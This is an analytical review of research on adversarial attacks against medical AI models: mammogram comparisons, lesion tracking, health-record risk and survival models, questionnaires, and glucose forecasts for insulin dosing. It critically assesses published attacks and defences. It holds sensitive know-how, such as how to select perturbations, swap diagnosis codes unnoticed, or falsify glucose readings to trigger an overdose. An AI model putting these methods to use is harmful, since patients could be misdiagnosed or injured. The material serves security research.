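An attention module then receives z_cur and d. For each part of z_cur, the module calculates how strongly each part of d relates to it, then adds a mixture of the parts of d, weighted by those strengths. It does the same for each part of d, using z_cur. The final layer combines the two updated lists into a cancer score. Other longitudinal models also use subtraction. *GLOMIA-Pro* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses the difference between two visits to grade knee arthritis and to predict how oesophageal cancer responds to treatment.

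The subtraction matters when an attacker alters only the current exam. If the perturbation moves the current features by δ, the attention module receives

z_cur + δ and d − δ

One altered image therefore distorts both of the module's inputs. The prior features are unchanged, but they reach the module only through d.

Zhou and colleagues assumed that the attacker does not know the target model's parameters or design. The attacker instead has a surrogate model that diagnoses cancer from the current exam alone, which is easier to obtain than a longitudinal model. The attacker alters the current exam by running I-FGSM, the repeated gradient method, on the surrogate for 15 steps with a perturbation size of 0.01. Brightness ran from −1 to 1, so this is a little over one grey level out of 256. The target then receives the altered current exam and the genuine prior exam.

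### Choosing among the altered exams

I-FGSM produces a new version of the image at every step, and an ordinary attack uses the last one. Zhou and colleagues instead kept the versions meant to cross the surrogate's boundary between "cancer" and "healthy", and chose among them by how far each was from the prior exam.

The idea came from the unaltered images. The average Euclidean (L2) distance between a woman's two exams was 0.38 in healthy women and 0.52 in women with cancer. A growing tumour adds to the ordinary variation between visits, so a longitudinal model may learn to treat a short distance as a sign of health. The attacker exploits this with a simple rule:

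- If the woman has cancer, use the altered current exam closest to her prior exam.
- If she is healthy, use the altered current exam farthest from it.

Suppose three altered versions of a woman's exam all fool the surrogate and lie 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 from her prior exam (these distances are invented). If she has cancer, the attacker submits the version at 0.40, which is almost as close to the prior exam as a healthy woman's exam usually is. If she is healthy, the attacker submits the version at 0.50, which is close to the average distance for women with cancer.

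Real candidates may be much closer together because each differs so little from the original. The preprint gives no distances for the versions the rule selected, so it is unclear how much the attack narrowed the gap between 0.52 and 0.38.

### What the attack did to the diagnoses

The table gives the target's average AUC. "Strongest rival" is the lowest AUC that any other attack in the study produced in that column.

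| Attack on the current exam | Surrogate | Target | Target after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.704 | 0.685 |
| Ordinary I-FGSM | Swin Transformer | 0.322 | 0.573 |
| I-FGSM aimed only at distance from the prior | Swin Transformer | 0.430 | 0.612 |
| Strongest rival | Swin Transformer | 0.286 | 0.570 |
| I-FGSM with distance-guided selection | Swin Transformer | 0.205 | 0.548 |
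| Ordinary I-FGSM | VGG | 0.450 | 0.595 |
| Strongest rival | VGG | 0.446 | 0.580 |
| I-FGSM with distance-guided selection | VGG | 0.418 | 0.577 |

When the attacker has altered both exams, the target model's AUC is 0.205, so it ranks a healthy woman above a woman with cancer about four times in five.

The ordinary attack, which ignores the earlier scan, caused about three-quarters of the total fall (0.382 of 0.499). An attack that targeted only the distance from the earlier scan, and not the surrogate's diagnosis, did less harm than the ordinary attack. Manipulating the apparent change between exams therefore helped mainly when added to an attack on the current image.

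Even the extra fall from 0.322 to 0.205 may not be entirely due to the prior. The selection rule also changes which of the 15 steps the attacker uses, and the last step does not always transfer best, because a perturbation can overfit the surrogate. The preprint does not compare the rule with a random choice among the same candidates or with the opposite rule, either of which would separate the two explanations.

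The attack was much weaker when the surrogate was VGG, an older convolutional network, than when it was another Swin Transformer, though the target's AUC still fell from 0.704 to below 0.5. Bortsova and colleagues likewise found that attacks on retinal images transferred best between similar models. An outsider who did not know which network a manufacturer had used would be closer to the VGG case, and might do worse still, because Zhou and colleagues describe no separate training data for the attacker.

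With VGG, however, the selection rule showed little clear advantage. The researchers divided the women into five groups and tested on each in turn. The AUC of 0.418 had a standard deviation of 0.100 across the five tests, so a lead of 0.028 over the strongest alternative could easily be due to chance. The lead with the Swin surrogate was more convincing, at 0.081 with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05.

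The researchers retrained the target model on a mixture of clean and perturbed exams. This adversarial training stopped the attack from reversing the ranking and reduced the fall in AUC from 0.499 to 0.137. But the retrained model's AUC on attacked exams was only 0.548, slightly better than guessing, so it would still be of little use on them. The selection rule's lead over the strongest rival also shrank to 0.022, well within the variation between tests.

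The attacker in this test did not adapt to the defence. The perturbations came from a surrogate model without adversarial training, and the study does not report a white-box attack on the retrained target. An attacker who knew about the defence might lower the AUC further.

### Does comparing scans make a model easier to fool?

Under the same attack, the surrogate's AUC fell from 0.670 to 0.000, while the longitudinal target's fell only to 0.205. This difference does not establish that prior exams protected the target, nor do the figures show that longitudinal models are especially vulnerable. The attacker had the surrogate's parameters but had to attack the target by transfer from the surrogate, which is harder whatever the target's design. A fair comparison would use one independent surrogate to attack both a single-exam model and a longitudinal one, or give the attacker full knowledge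 of both.

It is also unclear how much the target model relied on the prior exams. It scored 0.034 higher than the single-exam model on unaltered images, but its scores had a standard deviation of 0.054 across the five tests. If it learned mostly from the current exam, the experiment was in effect another transfer attack between single-image models. Researchers could easily check this by giving the target model another woman's prior exam and seeing whether its predictions change.

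Zhou and colleagues' AUC of 0.704 is modest for a model that diagnoses cancers already present. In *The Impact of Longitudinal Mammogram Alignment on Breast Cancer Risk Assessment*, Thrun, Hansen and colleagues (2025) reached 0.750 and 0.720 on two large public collections when predicting cancer within a year. The comparison is rough because the tasks and patients differ, but image size may partly explain the gap. Zhou and colleagues used images of 350 by 400 pixels, while Thrun and colleagues used images of 1,664 by 2,048, which have about 24 times as many pixels. Shrinking a mammogram to the smaller size can erase small specks of calcium that may indicate cancer.

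All the results come from one cohort, in which half the women had cancer, and from one view of one breast per woman. Every woman had to have a normal prior exam, which excluded those whose earlier exams already showed something suspicious and for whom a comparison may matter most. No clinician read the altered exams, so the results don't show whether a radiologist would have noticed the perturbation or overruled the model.

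To apply the selection rule, an attacker also needs the prior exam and the true diagnosis, which many attackers would lack. Anyone who can intercept the current exam on its way to a longitudinal model can probably copy the prior as well, because the model takes both as input. The diagnosis is harder to obtain, since nobody knows it for certain at screening, and a surrogate with an AUC of 0.670 would often predict it incorrectly.

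Many real attackers would not need the true diagnosis, though. A clinic that wanted to bill for more biopsies could push every exam towards "cancer", and a saboteur who wanted to hide tumours could push every exam towards "healthy". The AUC is a poor measure of such attacks, because moving all the scores in the same direction can leave their ranking unchanged. The attacks' effect depends on how many patients cross the cut-off for further tests, a number that Zhou and colleagues do not report.

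Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026) published a later version in conference proceedings under the same title, with two more authors. Its abstract describes the same 590 women and mentions neither a second cohort nor clinical readers. The main change is that it describes the attack as working against "existing defense mechanisms", while the preprint's abstract described it as still working after adversarial training. This suggests that the team tested further defences, but the new abstract gives no figures for them.

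### When successive scans do not line up

Longitudinal models can also fail without an attacker. A mammography machine compresses the breast slightly differently at each visit, and a patient never lies in a CT scanner in quite the same position, so the same tissue rarely falls on the same pixel in both scans. Many systems therefore begin with registration, in which software warps one scan to match the other.

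Thrun and colleagues measured what happens to breast cancer risk models without this step. These are their AUCs for predicting cancer within five years:

| Model input | EMBED collection | CSAW-CC collection |
|---|---|---|
| Current exam only | 0.666 | 0.685 |
| Current and prior exams, not aligned | 0.557 | 0.668 |
| Current and prior exams, best alignment method | 0.725 | 0.752 |

Adding an unaligned prior exam made the predictions worse than using no prior exam. The decline is clear in EMBED, where the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, but could be due to chance in CSAW-CC. Zhou and colleagues describe no alignment step in their target model, which is another reason to doubt that it made good use of the prior exams.

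Misalignment causes a different kind of error when software follows individual tumours. *Unstable Prompts, Unreliable Segmentations* (Rocholl, Smit and colleagues, 2025) tested ULS23, a model that outlines tumours in CT scans, on 300 scans from patients with metastatic melanoma. The model's input is a block cut from the scan, which should have a tumour at the centre. For a follow-up scan, registration maps the tumour's old coordinates onto the new images, and the software cuts a block there. It then treats the outlined object nearest the centre as the old tumour.

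This procedure lost the tumour or picked the wrong object in 26.3% of cases on the first scan and 31.8% on the follow-up. This rise understates the problem, because in another 31% of follow-up cases the tumour had disappeared and the model correctly outlined nothing. Without those cases, the error rate at follow-up is about 46%. Registration is probably not the only cause, because tumours also change in shape and appearance during treatment.

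To isolate the effect of position, the researchers took the 30 tumours that ULS23 had outlined best and moved the centre of the block away from each one in steps of 5 millimetres. The software identified every tumour correctly with no displacement, fewer than half at 10 millimetres, and almost none beyond 25 millimetres. The outlines stayed accurate up to about 20 millimetres, so at shorter distances the rule for matching old and new tumours seems to have caused most of the errors. Registration errors of more than 10 millimetres occurred in the real follow-up scans, although some of the larger artificial shifts would be unusual in practice.

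The experiment changed no pixel values and required no knowledge of the model's parameters. Rocholl and colleagues studied only accidental errors, but their results imply that someone able to change a stored coordinate could defeat this kind of tracking without any machine learning. Such tampering would be hard to recognise because it would look like an ordinary registration error.

*Exploiting Longitudinal Context in Clinician-Verified Interactive Lesion Tracking* (Kirchhoff, Rokuss et al., 2026) proposes that a clinician check the tumour's location before the model outlines it. Registration aligns the two scans and suggests a point on the new one, the clinician accepts or moves it, and the model then uses both scans to draw the outline. The Dice score measures how closely this outline overlaps with a radiologist's, on a scale from 0 to 100. On melanoma scans, the score rose from 60.7 with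 automatic placement to 73.7 with a verified point. On pancreatic cancer scans from another hospital, it rose only from 58.2 to 60.0.

No clinician took part in these tests. The researchers simulated the clinician's check by supplying the tumour's true centre, so the figures assume the check is always right. A real check should catch a badly misplaced point, whether an accident or an attacker caused it, but it would not protect against altered pixels around a correctly placed point.

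### Altering the stored prior

The attack on mammograms did not alter any prior exams. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have altered a stored prior scan and measured the effect on a longitudinal model's diagnosis. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* warns that false data could end up in the prior scans used for comparison. The article reports a talk at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology in which the radiologist Renato Cuocolo described a possible new form of ransom, where an attacker plants a small amount of false data in a hospital's systems and demands payment for a list of what is genuine.

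The design of the mammogram model gives some idea of what an experiment might find. If an attacker moves the prior features by δ, the attention module receives

z_cur and d + δ

The current features are intact, so any sign of cancer in the new image still reaches the module directly. A faint perturbation of the prior should therefore do less damage in this design than an equally strong one in the current exam. How much less would depend on how heavily the model had learned to rely on the difference.

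Some models hardly use the earlier scan. When Kirchhoff and colleagues trained a tracking network from scratch on both scans, it scored 54.0, slightly below the 55.8 of a network given only the follow-up. They explain that such networks tend to ignore the first scan. After pretraining on 2,606 synthetic pairs of scans, and with an added component that emphasises differences between the scans, the two-scan network scored 58.5, against 56.9 for a pretrained network given only the follow-up. Tampering with an earlier scan cannot affect a model that ignores it, so the risk should grow as developers build models that make better use of earlier scans.

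Content tampering could be more harmful than a faint perturbation. If someone added the mass seen in the current exam to the prior exam, a new tumour would look long-standing and probably harmless to both the radiologist and the model. The original report on the prior exam would still describe a normal breast, but that would help only if somebody reread it and noticed the contradiction.

Some systems compare their findings from each scan instead of the images. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* describes a production system that, for subtle changes, reads each study independently and then compares the two readings. Tampering with the earlier scan could still create or hide a difference, but it could not change how the system reads the current scan.

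A longer history may also limit what an attacker can achieve by altering one exam. AuntMinnie reports that risk scores rose by 1.13 points a year in women who developed cancer and by 0.09 in those who did not. If a clinic fits a straight line through seven yearly scores, lowering the last score by one point reduces the slope by only 3/28, or about 0.11 points a year. To reduce the slope from 1.13 to 0.09, an attacker would have to lower the last score by almost 10 points, which is impossible if it starts at 6.6 and cannot go below zero. The attacker could instead raise some early scores and lower some late ones, but that would mean altering several exams, including old ones in the archive.

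## How can changes to a patient's record over time alter a risk prediction?

A patient's record usually covers far more history than a pair of scans. Hospitals and insurers can use it in models that estimate risks such as dying in intensive care or developing heart failure. The methods for attacking these models come largely from image research and do not transfer easily, because records are very different from images.

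A patient's record is mostly empty because each visit includes only a few of the many possible diagnosis codes. *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) used insurance claims containing 8,692 different codes. The average patient in the heart-failure group had about 39 visits, with roughly four codes per visit. Each code is either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change it slightly, as they could by brightening a pixel by 2%.

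Laboratory results can move by small amounts, but they constrain one another. The acidity of the blood (pH), its bicarbonate and the pressure of carbon dioxide in it (PaCO₂) obey an equation:

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀( HCO₃⁻ / (0.03 × PaCO₂) )

A patient with a bicarbonate of 24 mmol/L and a PaCO₂ of 40 mmHg has a pH of 7.40. If someone changes the PaCO₂ in the record to 46, the pH should be 7.34, so a record that still lists 7.40 is inconsistent. *CaFA* (2025), a general method for attacking models that use tabular data, therefore distinguishes limits on single values from limits on the relations between values. An altered record that breaks either kind of limit could not occur in practice.

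The timing of a test result also affects what it means. A creatinine result that has doubled since yesterday means something different from the same result in a patient whose kidneys have worked poorly for years. Missing values are informative too, because clinicians order more tests when they are worried. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) used the pattern of missing values as the trigger for an attack. *ConformalShift* (2026) describes an attack that reorders events to target a heart monitor that recalibrates itself as delayed feedback arrives.

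### Nineteen measurements over 48 hours

In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Sun, Tang and colleagues attacked a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. They used 37,559 series of measurements from MIMIC-III, a research collection of records from a Boston hospital. Each series had 6 vital signs and 13 laboratory results at 48 hourly points, for a total of 912 entries. Of these series, 11% ended in the patient's death. The model was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes the hours in order and updates a running summary as it goes. Its AUC on unaltered records was 0.909. It flagged 81% of the patients who died, but 59% of the patients it flagged survived.

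The attacker in this study knows the model's parameters and wants to change few entries, since altering many at once could suggest a disease that the patient never had. The researchers searched for the altered record X̃ that minimises

max{ Z_old(X̃) − Z_new(X̃), 0 } + λ · Σ |X̃ᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ|

Here X is the original record, and Z_old and Z_new are the model's raw scores for its original prediction and for the opposite one. The max term is positive while the original prediction has the higher score and reaches zero when the prediction is about to flip. The sum adds up the absolute sizes of all the edits, and λ sets how heavily they are penalised.

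Penalizing the sum of the edits' absolute sizes keeps the number of edits low. Suppose the attacker has to raise a score by 1, and each unit of change to creatinine adds 10 to the score, while each unit of change to sodium adds 5. The solution with the lowest penalty changes only creatinine, by 0.10. If the penalty were the sum of the squared edits, the best solution would change creatinine by 0.08 and sodium by 0.04, and in a table of 912 entries it would alter almost all of them slightly.

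The search alternates between two operations. It first moves the entries in the direction that brings the prediction closer to flipping. It then applies soft thresholding to each entry's deviation d from the original record:

S_τ(d) = sign(d) · max(|d| − τ, 0)

The threshold τ rises with λ. If τ is 0.02, a deviation of +0.10 shrinks to +0.08 and one of −0.10 shrinks to −0.08. Any deviation smaller than 0.02 in either direction becomes zero, which restores the original value. Entries with little influence on the prediction keep returning to where they started, and only the influential ones stay changed. (The paper prints a one-sided formula that would erase every decrease. Its results include decreases, so the researchers presumably ran the standard version.)

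They repeated the search with different values of λ and kept, for each patient, the altered record that best combined few edits with small ones. Changing about 3% of the entries (about 27 of 912), each by less than 0.15 of that measurement's range, was enough to make the model predict death for more than half of the patients it had correctly expected to survive. These errors were false alarms. It was harder to produce the more dangerous error, in which the model predicts survival for a dying patient.

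Most edits fell in the last hours before the prediction. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM, which tends to lose older information. Missing data may also have contributed. Half of the series had 32 hourly points or fewer, and the researchers filled the missing early hours with a placeholder, so there was nothing to edit in the first 16 hours or more for those patients. Breathing rate, oxygen saturation and sodium were exceptions to the pattern and tended to be more sensitive earlier in the stay.

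### Is 0.15 of the range a small change?

The researchers defined the range after removing outliers, meaning values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) beyond the quartiles. The remaining values span at most four interquartile ranges, so 0.15 of the range is at most 0.6 of an interquartile range.

Suppose that the middle half of sodium results lies between 136 and 141 mmol/L. The remaining values then run from 128.5 to 148.5 mmol/L, and 0.15 of that range is 3 mmol/L. For comparison, the American Proficiency Institute's *CLIA Regulated Analytes* (2026) lists how far a US laboratory's result on a test sample may stray from the target value. The quartiles in the table are illustrative guesses, not figures from the study.

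| Measurement | Assumed middle half | 0.15 of the range | Tolerance for US laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 136–141 mmol/L | 3 mmol/L | ±4 mmol/L |
| Potassium | 3.8–4.5 mmol/L | 0.42 mmol/L | ±0.3 mmol/L |
| pH | 7.35–7.44 | 0.054 | ±0.04 |
| PaCO₂ | 35–45 mmHg | 6 mmHg | ±5 mmHg or 8%, whichever is greater |

Under these assumptions, the sodium edit is small, and few clinicians would question a result of 141 when the true value was 138. The largest permitted edits to the other three slightly exceed the laboratory tolerance. Regulators based these tolerances on laboratory data and clinical relevance, according to the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022). But they use them to score laboratories, and a change within tolerance may still harm a patient. Laboratory errors also tend to be independent, whereas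 the attack changes about 27 entries in directions chosen so that their effects add up.

A bigger doubt is whether anyone could make these edits in a real record. Laboratories do not usually measure albumin or magnesium every hour, and Sun and colleagues filled each gap with the average of the patient's other results, so many of the 912 entries are averages rather than laboratory results. The attack can change a single filled-in hour on its own, but someone tampering with the hospital's own files could change only a real result, which would shift the average and every hour filled with it. The 3% figure applies to the processed table, and nobody knows how many real results an attacker would have to alter.

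### Swapping diagnosis codes

*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) introduced LAVA, a method for altering records made up of codes. LAVA chooses which entries to alter by combining how strongly the model's output responds to each entry with how much weight the model's attention mechanism gives it. It aims to make as few edits as possible and to avoid those most likely to be noticed.

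LAVA reduced the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08 in models with attention. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and recall is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. The area is roughly the average precision across all cut-offs. Random guessing scores about the same as the share of patients who have the disease, so we need to know how common the disease was to judge how bad 0.08 is.

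Unlike LAVA, which needs access to the inside of the model, Ye and colleagues' MedAttacker needs only the risk score that the model returns. It measures each visit's contribution by comparing the score with and without that visit, using only the history up to that point. It then removes one code at a time and measures how much the score changes. These measurements set the starting probabilities for choosing a visit and a code within it. For each chosen code, MedAttacker tries up to ten substitutes from the same disease category and keeps the one that changes the score most. It uses reinforcement learning to make choices that work well more likely on later attempts.

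The researchers allowed five substitutions per patient and access to 20 visits. The table shows the share of all test patients whose prediction changed from right to wrong.

| Target model | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN, a recurrent network | 9.0% | 8.8% | 14.7% |
| SAnD, a transformer | 3.5% | 12.9% | 4.4% |
| HiTANet, which uses the timing of visits | 23.1% | 21.9% | 26.8% |
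| Average | 11.8% | 14.6% | 15.3% |

When Ye and colleagues ran LAVA against RETAIN, the attack succeeded for only 11% to 12% of patients, despite having full access to the model. Random substitutions changed about 1% of predictions. LAVA's percentages slightly understate its success rate because the total includes patients the model had already misclassified, but they are still far below the near-total failures reported for scans. The contrast with the drop in area under the curve to 0.08 is probably due partly to the different measures. LAVA succeeds only when a patient's score crosses a cut-off, while the area under the curve can fall whenever patients change places in the ranking.

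Giving the attacker access to more of the patient's history helped as much as allowing more edits, because a longer record offers more places to search for a weak point. Against HiTANet on the heart-failure data, raising the number of substitutions from 5 to 15 increased the success rate from 23.1% to 30.5%. Keeping to 5 substitutions but letting the attacker alter any of 40 visits instead of 20 increased it to 31.3%.

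Ye and colleagues recommend transformers as the more robust design, citing SAnD's results for heart failure and dementia, but on the kidney data SAnD was more vulnerable to attack than RETAIN. The robustness of transformers matters more now than in 2021, because large models trained on patients' whole histories typically use them, as *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes. Outside medicine, *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) found that small crafted changes could badly degrade large general-purpose forecasting models, so size and broad training don't guarantee robustness.

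### Changing who comes first

Survival models estimate how long a patient has before a particular event, and hospitals could use them to decide whom to treat first. In *SurvAttack*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) attacked four of these models, using data from 77,809 patients of a university medical centre. The event was acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. For 84% of the patients, the record ended before any injury occurred. These patients are called censored, because only a minimum time to injury is known for them.

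The attack needs only the predicted time. For every code in the record, it calculates how the prediction would change if the code disappeared or if a related code joined it, and gives each possible edit a score:

h = ΔF · e^(λs)

ΔF is the change in predicted time, s is the similarity between the edited and original records, and λ sets how much s counts. The program works down the list from the best score and keeps every edit that moves the prediction in the intended direction. When a listed edit would remove a code, the program also tries replacing the code. It stops when the prediction reaches its target or the record has become too different from the original.

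Two limits are meant to keep the edits realistic. First, a new code must belong to the same small group as an existing code in the standard classification of diseases or drugs, and more than 75% of patients with the existing code must also have the new one. Second, a separate neural network turns the original and edited records into lists of numbers, and the similarity of the two lists must be at least 0.90.

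The researchers measured the damage with the concordance index, or c-index, which is the share of patient pairs with a known true order that the model ranks correctly. Random guessing gives a c-index of 0.5.

| Survival model | c-index before | After random edits | After SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.084 |
| DeepSurv | 0.693 | 0.564 | 0.057 |
| N-MTLR | 0.624 | 0.475 | 0.059 |
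| DeepHit | 0.653 | 0.332 | 0.069 |

After the attack, the models put more than nine pairs in ten in the wrong order. (Truly random edits should push the index towards 0.5, so DeepHit's 0.332 suggests that the "random" edits were not entirely random.)

Such a complete reversal requires information that nobody would have at the time of the prediction. The procedure edits all 3,549 test patients and sorts those with a kidney injury by when it happened. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might learn who is urgent from a doctor's early judgement, but that would be less precise. The attacker would not have to edit every patient, though. Altering only the 565 who went on to have an injury lowered the index to between 0.09 and 0.27, because every pair with a known order includes at least one of them.

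A more realistic aim would be to move one patient up the queue. In the researchers' example, the program made 11 edits to a record of 44 codes, removing two codes, replacing four and adding five. The predicted time fell from 6.03 to 4.32, while the true value was 6.86.

Here too, the program made the most edits to the most recent part of the record. The fifth and last visit received 63% of the additions, 52% of the removals and 55% of the replacements, but that may be because it contained more codes. In the example patient's record, the last visit held 34 of the 44 codes and received seven edits, while the earlier visits held ten codes and received four, so the program edited the earlier visits more heavily relative to their number of codes.

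### False answers to a questionnaire

In the attacks described so far, the model receives a finished record. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) tested a system that builds the record by asking questions. It chooses each question based on earlier answers, asks at most eight, and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. A false early answer could therefore also change later questions. The questions come from a large US health survey, and the system's AUC was 0.86.

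Liu ran six attacks, each with full knowledge of the model, on 1,000 people whom the model had classified correctly. The average success rate ranged from 33% for the one-step FGSM to 65% for AutoAttack, which combines several methods. These averages cover seven limits on the size of the change, some of them very large. Answers range from −1 to 1, so the highest limit, 2.0, allows any answer to be changed to any other. At the lowest limit, 0.1, the success rates ranged from 18% to 37%.

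Even those lower figures are doubtful. Many of the 50 possible questions, such as whether the person has ever smoked 100 cigarettes, have a fixed set of answers. Shifting an answer by 0.1 does not produce a valid one, and rounding to the nearest valid answer would undo the attack.

### Would a clinician accept the altered record?

None of these experiments included a review by clinicians, so the argument that the changes are plausible depends on the limits the researchers programmed. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the wider field, warns that attacks on tabular data often produce unrealistic records when their designers ignore feasibility. It found 14 studies whose rules were hand-coded from expert knowledge, and notes that incomplete rules let invalid examples through.

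Sun and colleagues imposed no strict limits of this kind. Their attacks that pushed the model towards predicting death relied heavily on PaCO₂ and bicarbonate, which ranked second and third among the 19 measurements, while pH ranked twelfth. This suggests that the attack often changed two of the three values in the acidity equation without adjusting the third. An intensive-care doctor might well notice the mismatch, and a simple software check could certainly detect it.

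MedAttacker replaces codes in a patient's record with others from the same disease category, which Ye and colleagues say keeps the altered record looking reasonable to people. In their example, three substitutions lowered a patient's heart-failure score from 0.70 to 0.33. One replaced alcohol abuse at the second visit with alcohol dependence in remission, although the next two visits still list alcohol abuse. Another replaced low back pain with a neck disorder. Each new code looks ordinary by itself, and a reader would notice the problem only by reading the visits in sequence.

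SurvAttack has the most elaborate limits on edits, but the diagnosis it added most often, in 12.4% of attacks, was a heart attack. A clinician who saw that code would expect to find the blood tests, heart tracings and discharge letter that a real heart attack leaves. The requirement that two codes often occur together also makes more sense for additions than for replacements, since drugs that patients take together are not necessarily substitutes for each other. The similarity measure seems lenient too, since the example patient's 44-code record still scored 0.96 after 11 edits. The measure uses a network trained on survival data, so a high score means that two records are alike for predicting survival, which is not how a doctor would compare them.

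Liu wrote 247 rules and reports a 97.6% success rate in generating plausible examples. That figure means that 41 of the 42 combinations of attack and limit passed an initial check of whether values fell within bodily limits, not that 97.6% of altered patients did. Some of the rules concern blood glucose or blood pressure, neither of which is among the 50 questions. The rules also test only whether a patient with the altered values could exist, while an attacker needs a change that the original patient could plausibly have undergone. When an attack cut the body mass index of an obese 25-year-old from 35 to 18, the program raised it to 22.5 and accepted the result, although that still implies the loss of more than a third of the person's weight. Liu also counts a change of age from 45 to 55 as realistic ageing or measurement uncertainty.

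A clinician who knows the patient is hard to fool, but many records never reach one. *The Ontological Attack Surface* (2026) argues that administrative codes already diverge from clinical reality in measurable ways, such as upcoding, and that an attacker can exploit each kind of divergence. Where wrong codes are common, one more will not stand out, and an insurer's software that receives only the codes cannot compare them with the notes. Changes made within the limits in MedAttacker and SurvAttack might pass that kind of check even if they would not convince a ward doctor.

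### Finding measurements that deserve rechecking

Sun and colleagues designed their attack mainly to identify results that staff should check because a small change could reverse a prediction. They calculated a susceptibility score for each measurement at each hour by multiplying the largest edit that the attack made there in any patient by the share of patients in whom it made one. When the scores were added up over the 48 hours, sodium scored highest for false predictions of death and creatinine for false predictions of survival. Blood pressure and temperature scored near the bottom for false predictions of death, and temperature scored lowest for false predictions of survival. The researchers suggest that hospitals could also use the scores to decide how often to repeat expensive tests. In *Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery for Electronic Health Records via Adversarial Attack*, Zhang,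 Zhang and colleagues (2021) search MIMIC-III for patterns over time that could similarly guide patient monitoring.

The idea is sensible, but the score does not fit it well because it rises with the size of the edit. A measurement that reverses the prediction only after a large change can therefore outrank one that needs a tiny change, even though the second should be rechecked first. The attack also alters many entries together, whereas a mislabelled tube or a badly calibrated machine produces a simpler error. A better test would change one measurement at a time by the size of its typical error.

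*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) adds random noise to a patient's creatinine at every time step, leaves the measurements of circulation unchanged, and records how much a model's recommended sepsis treatment changes. The paper counts a strong response as a fault, on the grounds that creatinine should not drive those treatment decisions. The same response could be appropriate in a model that predicts death, because failing kidneys are a real danger sign. Sensitivity alone does not show whether the model is flawed or the measurement matters, although an important result may deserve a second look in either case.

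Sun and colleagues did not test whether rechecking the high-scoring measurements would have corrected any predictions. Existing data might be enough to find out, because intensive-care units often measure sodium both on a blood-gas machine and in the main laboratory within a short time. Researchers could check how often the two results differ enough to change the model's prediction.

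## What happens when manipulated readings guide repeated treatment?

Hospital staff can recheck a sodium result before they act on a risk score. Insulin treatment leaves much less time for checks, so a false glucose reading can lead to a wrong dose before anyone questions it. People with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies no longer make insulin, adjust their doses throughout the day, and some use a pump that does this automatically every few minutes.

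### From a reading to a dose and back again

Insulin lowers blood glucose. If it falls below about 70 mg/dL (hypoglycaemia), the person may lose consciousness, have a seizure or, in severe cases, die within hours. High glucose usually does damage more slowly, although a serious lack of insulin can kill within days.

The loop starts with a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a wearable sensor that measures glucose every few minutes and sends each reading to a phone app by Bluetooth. A model uses recent readings, meals and insulin doses to forecast glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and the app turns the forecast into a recommended dose. The patient may inject the dose, approve it for a pump to deliver, or let the pump deliver it automatically. The insulin takes up to six hours to act fully, and its effects appear in later readings, which the model uses for its next forecasts.

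Suppose a patient's glucose is 90 mg/dL and would stay there. The target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50. With a correct forecast, the app recommends no extra insulin. If altered readings push the forecast to 160, it recommends

(160 − 110) / 50 = 1 unit

That unit of insulin would lower the patient's glucose from 90 to about 40, which is dangerously low. This estimate leaves out food, exercise and the hormones that raise glucose when it falls too far. The insulin cannot be removed, so the remedy is to eat sugar, which the patient can do only while awake.

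The harm one false reading can do depends partly on how the insulin is delivered. An injection delivers the whole unit at once. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an automatic system that sets the pump's rate for half an hour but recalculates it every five minutes. If that system spread the extra unit over the half hour, only a sixth of it would be in the body when the next reading arrived, enough to lower glucose by about 8 mg/dL. If that reading were correct, the pump could stop, so an attacker would have to keep falsifying readings to deliver the whole unit. Dosing programs also subtract insulin that is still active, so with a constant false reading of 160, the program would replace the first unit as it wore off rather than add another every five minutes.

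### Pushing the forecast upwards

In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) tested how often altered readings could produce a falsely high forecast. They modelled their scenario on DreaMed Advisor Pro, an FDA-authorised app. Its maker keeps the algorithm confidential, so they instead attacked a public LSTM network from 2020 that processes past readings both forwards and backwards. The data came from the OhioT1DM research collection and covered six people with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks.

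The attacker in this study can change only the continuous glucose monitor readings, but can see the patient's meals and insulin doses on a compromised phone. A search program tries changes and ranks them by their effect on the model's forecast. The researchers call this a black-box attack, though the ranking seems to require access to the model's forecasts or a good copy of the model.

Altered readings had to be between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting test and between 180 and 499 mg/dL for an after-meal test. The researchers count glucose above the lower limits as high, and 499 is the highest value in the data. The table shows how often the attack turned a normal or low result into a high one.

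| True state and test | Patient hardest to fool | Patient easiest to fool |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal, after a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low, fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low, after a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

Before the attack, the typical forecast error (root-mean-square error) averaged about 18 mg/dL across seven models, one for each of the six patients and one trained on all six. Under attack, the errors rose in both tests and were consistently larger in the after-meal test, though the paper plots them without giving the values.

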